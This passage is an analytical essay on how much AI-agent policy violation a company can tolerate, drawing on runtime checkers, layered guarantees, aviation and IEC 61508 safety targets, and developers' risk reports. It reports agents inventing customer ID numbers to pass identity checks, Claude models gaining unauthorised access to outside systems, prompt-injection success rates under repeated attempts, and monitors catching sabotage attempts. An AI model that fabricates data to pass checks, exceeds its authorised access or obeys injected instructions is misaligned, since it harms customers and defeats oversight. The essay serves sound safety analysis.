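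It does show that these models performed poorly after a refusal. After at least one intervention, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21% of the simpler tasks, and success in complex retail tasks was close to zero. The checks also made the agents use 2 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Agents that completed a task in violation of the policy did so mainly by inventing a customer's identification number to get past the identity check. An ordinary program could catch many of these cases by checking whether the number appeared in what the customer had written.

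The figure of under 5% can't be attributed to the checker alone, since models this small may complete few tasks safely even without one. Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating because it rests on one study in one type of environment. They also report a contrasting result from Agent-C, which prevents the model from generating a tool call that would break a rule and makes it generate a permitted one instead. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and the share of useful results from 66.1% to 70.6%. How blocking affects usefulness therefore depends partly on whether the system helps the agent find a permitted way to continue.

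False alarms are another drawback. If a checker wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, it will interrupt about 18% of runs with 20 actions. An operator can reduce these interruptions by making the checker less strict, but it may then let more violations through.

### Combining the guarantees of several layers

A company can use several checkers if no single one covers every danger. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose three layers in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, using a robot in a care home as an example. The user layer checks the plan against the user's wishes and the home's policies. The operational layer checks whether conditions are suitable, for instance whether a room is closed for a medical procedure. The functional layer controls speed and force as the robot moves.

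Each layer has a contract that states what it assumes and what it then guarantees with some probability. The guarantee of one layer is the assumption of the next. The robot is safe only if all three guarantees hold, and the chance of this is

P(user) × P(operational, given user) × P(functional, given both).

Probabilities of 99%, 98% and 97% multiply to 94.1%. The formula is exact even if the layers aren't independent, because the second and third probabilities apply only to runs in which the earlier guarantees held. Testers have to measure those two probabilities on such runs. If they measure each layer separately and multiply the results, they are assuming independence.

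That assumption is doubtful when layers share a language model. If the same model reviews the plan and judges the surroundings, one misleading prompt can cause both layers to fail. The table shows why this matters for three layers that each fail in 10% of runs. In the middle column, each layer guards against a different danger, so all three must work. In the last column, all three check for the same violation, so only one needs to work.

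| How failures coincide | All three layers work | All three miss the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 72.9% | 0.1% |
| Always together | 90% | 10% |
| Never together | 70% | 0 |

Bensalem and colleagues argue that a shared model makes their limits too cautious but not wrong. The middle column supports this, because failures that coincide affect fewer runs in total. With backup checks, coinciding failures raise the risk instead, and assuming independence would understate it by a factor of 100. The same problem arises when one copy of a model reviews another copy's deletions.

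They recommend using different models in different layers, but warn that this makes the layers' failures only partly independent, since the models share much of their training data and all the layers process the same plan. A functional layer that doesn't use a language model makes the failures more independent.

Their claim that three layers are "structurally required" is less convincing. They argue that the information for the three checks becomes available at different times, so a check at one moment can't cover them all. But one program could run checks at all three moments, and they would count that as three layers. Some rules also need only one check. When the office agent requests a deletion, the log already records whether an employee has confirmed it. If the delete command meets the three conditions for refusal, an unconfirmed deletion remains impossible even when every layer that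 relies on a language model fails.

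## Which violations can be allowed a nonzero rate

A company can accept some wrong deletions if it notices them and can restore the records, but it can't accept the destruction of its backups, because it would have nothing to restore from. Most cases are less obvious. The four main ways to decide which violations to tolerate are to allow none of the worst acts, set a tolerated rate for each class of harm, minimize expected harm, or compare the agent with a person doing the same job.

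### Four ways to set the limit

Zero tolerance applies to acts that are catastrophic or can't be undone. The best argument for it is that a company can learn only from mistakes it survives. It can find and fix the cause of the first few wrong deletions, but once the backups are gone, a fix comes too late. Critics reply that almost every useful action has some irreversible effect, such as sending an email, so an agent barred from all irreversible acts could do very little. The rule therefore also needs a threshold of severity. It also shifts some of the risk to people, since an administrator who deletes old backups in the agent's place can make mistakes too.

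A tolerated rate sets the maximum number of violations per year for each class of harm, with lower maximums for worse harms. Dividing that maximum by the number of runs per year gives a limit on the violation probability p, so the limit becomes stricter as the company uses the agent more. Auditors can check a stated number. The main objection is that a company can write down any number, including one that no test could support.

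Minimising expected harm means multiplying the probability of each violation by its cost and weighing the result against the cost of precautions. Suppose restoring a deleted record costs €200. At 1 violation in 2,000 runs, the office agent causes 10 cents of expected damage per run. A checker that prevents 90% of the violations saves 9 cents per run, so it is worth using if it costs 2 cents per run. If it also wrongly blocks 2% of runs, at €5 each, that adds 10 cents per run, and the checker costs more than it saves. Neither a zero-tolerance rule nor a tolerated rate includes this comparison. But the method needs a probability for every harm, and the probabilities of the worst harms are the hardest to estimate. If the probability of a disaster is between one in a million and one in a billion, the expected harm is uncertain by a factor of 1,000.

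If we judge the agent against a person, it only has to do better. If employees wrongly delete a record in 1 task out of 1,000, the office agent would halve the losses, and a company that insisted on perfection would keep the worse option. However, an agent may do far more tasks than the people it replaces, and it may make mistakes that no person would.

### An attacker who can retry

All four rules are easier to apply to accidents than to attacks. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. If the agent ignores them, the attacker can try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a test by the security company Gray Swan. The last column shows what would happen if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

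| Attempts | Measured success | With an independent 4.7% chance each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The measured rate rises thirteenfold, but more slowly than it would if attempts were independent, probably because some targets were much harder to attack than others.

A tolerated rate per attempt therefore offers little protection, because the attacker decides how many attempts to make. A company can limit the chance that a whole campaign succeeds only if it also limits the campaign's length, for instance by blocking suspicious senders. An expected-harm calculation has to use the harm the attacker would choose, not the average harm. A person who receives a hundred suspicious requests will probably become wary, whereas an agent that starts each run afresh has no memory of the earlier ones.

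An agent that lacks a permission can't use it, however many times an attacker tries. Willison (2026), a software developer, discussed a test in which 6,000 attacks had failed and still advised against deploying an agent where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage. By the rule of three, 6,000 independent failures would put the success rate below 0.05% per attempt, with 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.05%, an attacker with 10,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and a more skilled attacker might need far fewer attempts. Dziemian (2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. They succeeded at least once against every model.

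### Failures shared by all copies

A company that tolerates 100 wrong deletions a year may be expecting about two a week. If an update makes every copy of the agent misread old removal flags, all 100 could happen within minutes. Adding up the expected harm of single deletions would understate the damage, because a support team that can easily restore two records a week may be unable to restore thousands in one morning. Comparing the agent with human clerks can also mislead, because 500 clerks are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same day. The company therefore also needs to limit how much can go wrong at once, for example by having a program suspend the delete command after 20 deletions in an hour.

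Shared causes also make average rates hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or about 1 in 120 million. But all four happened in security tests built by one partner. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts where Anthropic thought internet access was possible had found three of the four incidents, or 1 in 47,000.

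The rate was far higher in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The models and tasks differed, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off in these tests. None of the three rates is a general probability that Claude will commit a violation, because each depends on which runs were counted.

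### Harms that cannot be averaged away

Some losses are too large to be offset by gains elsewhere. Suppose the office agent saves €1 per run, or €10 million a year at 10 million runs. It also has a 0.5% chance each year of destroying the backups, which would cost €1 billion and end the company. The expected loss is €5 million a year, so the calculation favours using the agent. Over 20 years, however, the company has a 9.5% chance of being ruined, after which it would collect no more savings.

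Defenders of expected harm can reply that the end of the company should count as worse than a loss of €1 billion. That answers the example, but the result depends on how much worse, and deciding that is as much a matter of judgement as choosing a severity class.

Averaging over people has a similar problem, because the company collects the savings while the customers whose records disappear bear part of the loss. An agent could also lose half as many records as the employees did but lose them all from one small group of customers. That group would be worse off than before, even though the agent beat the human average. Zero tolerance avoids these problems for the acts it covers, but it gives no guidance on the many smaller harms it doesn't cover.

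### How aviation reached one in a billion

Aviation combines tolerated failure rates with strict design rules. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US regulator's guidance for large aircraft, sorts failures by severity and gives an acceptable average rate for each class.

| Class | Typical effect on people | Highest rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
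| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the last figure comes from. Faults in aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of accidents, or four per 10 million flight hours. The target for all systems combined became less than one per 10 million. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of the target, or one per billion flight hours.

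Aircraft manufacturers can show that they meet the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours without flying that long. Following the guidance, they assume that any single part will fail, however unlikely that is, and show that this failure alone can't cause a catastrophe. They can then multiply the probabilities of separate failures. If one part has a 1-in-1,000 chance of having already failed unnoticed, and the other fails once in a million hours, the combined rate is one in a billion hours. This only works if the failures are independent, so manufacturers also have to look for common causes.

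For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts "development assurance", which means systematic checks of the requirements, the design and the finished system, with more rigour where a failure would be worse. The FAA treats numerical targets as a supplement to engineering judgement. Meeting them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" that a design complies with the rules.

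In some cases the FAA doesn't require a numerical probability. Too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to work out its probability, so the FAA instead requires certain evacuation equipment to have particular design features or pass specific reliability tests. The FAA also considers it infeasible at present to quantify the probability of errors by crews or maintenance staff. Comparing an agent with a person may therefore be difficult, since the human error rate may be unknown too.

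The rule about single failures applies well to agents. A company that followed it would assume that the office agent will one day ask to destroy the backups, and would make sure that the request alone isn't enough to destroy them. A second copy of the same model would be a poor second barrier.

The aviation rates apply less well to attacks. In the definitions published by Sofema Aviation Services (2023), a training company, an external "event" can be a gust of wind, a lightning strike or a collision with a bird, but not sabotage.

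### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, sets targets for individual safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and a higher level allows fewer dangerous failures.

The table's per-demand rates come from Green Hills Software's *IEC 61508 FAQ Frequently Asked Questions*, which mislabels them as hourly. The hourly rates come from Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a page about a related machinery standard that covers only the first three levels.

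| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | – |

In the office example, the permission check on the delete command is the closest equivalent of a safety function. The rates per demand are for functions that have to act at most once a year. At 10 million runs a year, the agent would request about 5,000 unconfirmed deletions, so the hourly rates apply. A check that met SIL 2 would have less than a 1% chance of a dangerous failure in a year.

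However, the hourly rates refer to random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. Software doesn't wear out, but a bug in the check will let through the same kind of request every time, and no hardware failure rate covers this. Safety standards deal with such faults through quality control, verification and failure analysis. They also require redundancy. Under IEC 62061, a subsystem with no backup can reach SIL 3 only if at least 99% of its failures are safe. If the subsystem can tolerate one fault, 90% is enough.

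### Three harms at 10 million runs a year

The next table applies tolerated rates to the office agent. The limits are invented, but a company could defend them. The number of clean runs required is calculated at 95% confidence, assuming that the runs are independent and the judge is perfect.

| Harm | Tolerated per year | Implied p | Clean runs needed | Possible support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misworded email | 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 299 | Testing |
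| Wrongly deleted record | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | Very large test, or a permission check |
| Destroyed backups | 1-in-10,000 chance | 1 in 100 billion | about 300 billion | Removed permission |

If correcting a misworded email takes a minute, correcting 100,000 takes about 1,700 hours, or roughly one employee's working year. The company can compare this with the time the agent saves. The limit applies only to clumsy wording. An email that sends one customer's data to another belongs in a more serious class, because the company cannot undo the disclosure.

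The office agent makes 5,000 unconfirmed deletions a year, 50 times the second limit. A test of 300,000 runs, equal to about eleven days of its normal work, is possible in a sandbox but expensive, and many of the runs would not be independent. A permission check would be cheaper and would also stop an attacker who keeps trying. The limit of 100 is reasonable only as long as the backups are safe and the company can restore the records from them.

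For the backups, 300 billion runs would take 30,000 years at the normal rate, so the company should instead give the agent no account that can change or delete the backups, and keep one copy offline. As with the permission check, whoever reviewed the access rights may have overlooked something, but this doubt doesn't grow with the number of runs. The company's total risk still includes fires, stolen passwords and mistakes by administrators, so the agent should account for only part of the tolerated 1 in 10,000.

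### What AI developers and regulators state

AI developers publish measured rates for some attacks but usually describe the most serious risks in words. In March 2026, VentureBeat compared what three developers had published about prompt injection. Only Anthropic had shown how the success rate rises with the number of attempts, from 1 to 200. For a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reported that an automated attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and in 2.09% with safeguards switched on. These are measured rates for a particular set of attacks, not limits on how many may succeed. A rate of 2.09% might be acceptable for an agent confined to a sandbox but not for one that can change a bank's live systems.

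In June 2026 OpenAI described a method for making similar forecasts of how often a model will misbehave after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5. The method covers behaviour as rare as about 1 in 200,000 messages, which would still mean about 50 cases in 10 million messages.

Decisions about releasing a model mostly depend on capability thresholds, which concern what the model can do, rather than risk thresholds, which limit how likely a given amount of harm may be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) draw this distinction in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They found that AI companies seemed to use only capability thresholds. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but basing decisions mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates become more reliable. Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly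 agree to define levels of risk in terms of a model's capabilities, and can choose to add risk estimates.

A capability threshold doesn't give the probability of a violation, and experts can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

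A threshold also limits risk only if crossing it has consequences. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the criticism that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't provide enough assurance of safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

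Anthropic's published conclusions use words rather than numbers to rate the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company's rating had risen from "very low" to "low" by August 2026. A reader can't tell from the two labels alone whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

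Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. For most reversible ones, it argues that a model would probably make many attempts, that monitoring would catch at least one, and that staff could then respond. This can work even with a weak monitor. If a monitor has an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one in ten. But if a single success does irreversible damage, the monitor may get only one chance, and it will miss that attempt 70% of the time. The report gives a separate argument for irreversible threats inside the company and concludes that Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from them too.

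Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess agreed with the report that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities, not safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. If limited abilities are the main reason the risk is low, the rating could become outdated as soon as a more capable model arrives, even with equally good safeguards.

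Describing the risk of a catastrophe in words can be reasonable, because nobody has the data to calculate its probability, and a figure such as 1 in 10,000 would suggest more precision than the evidence supports. But claims made in words are hard to prove wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that others could verify or falsify. The FAA, which faces a milder form of this problem, pairs each of its verbal terms with a range of rates. "Remote", for example, means between about 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, so an engineer's claim that a failure is remote can be shown to be wrong.
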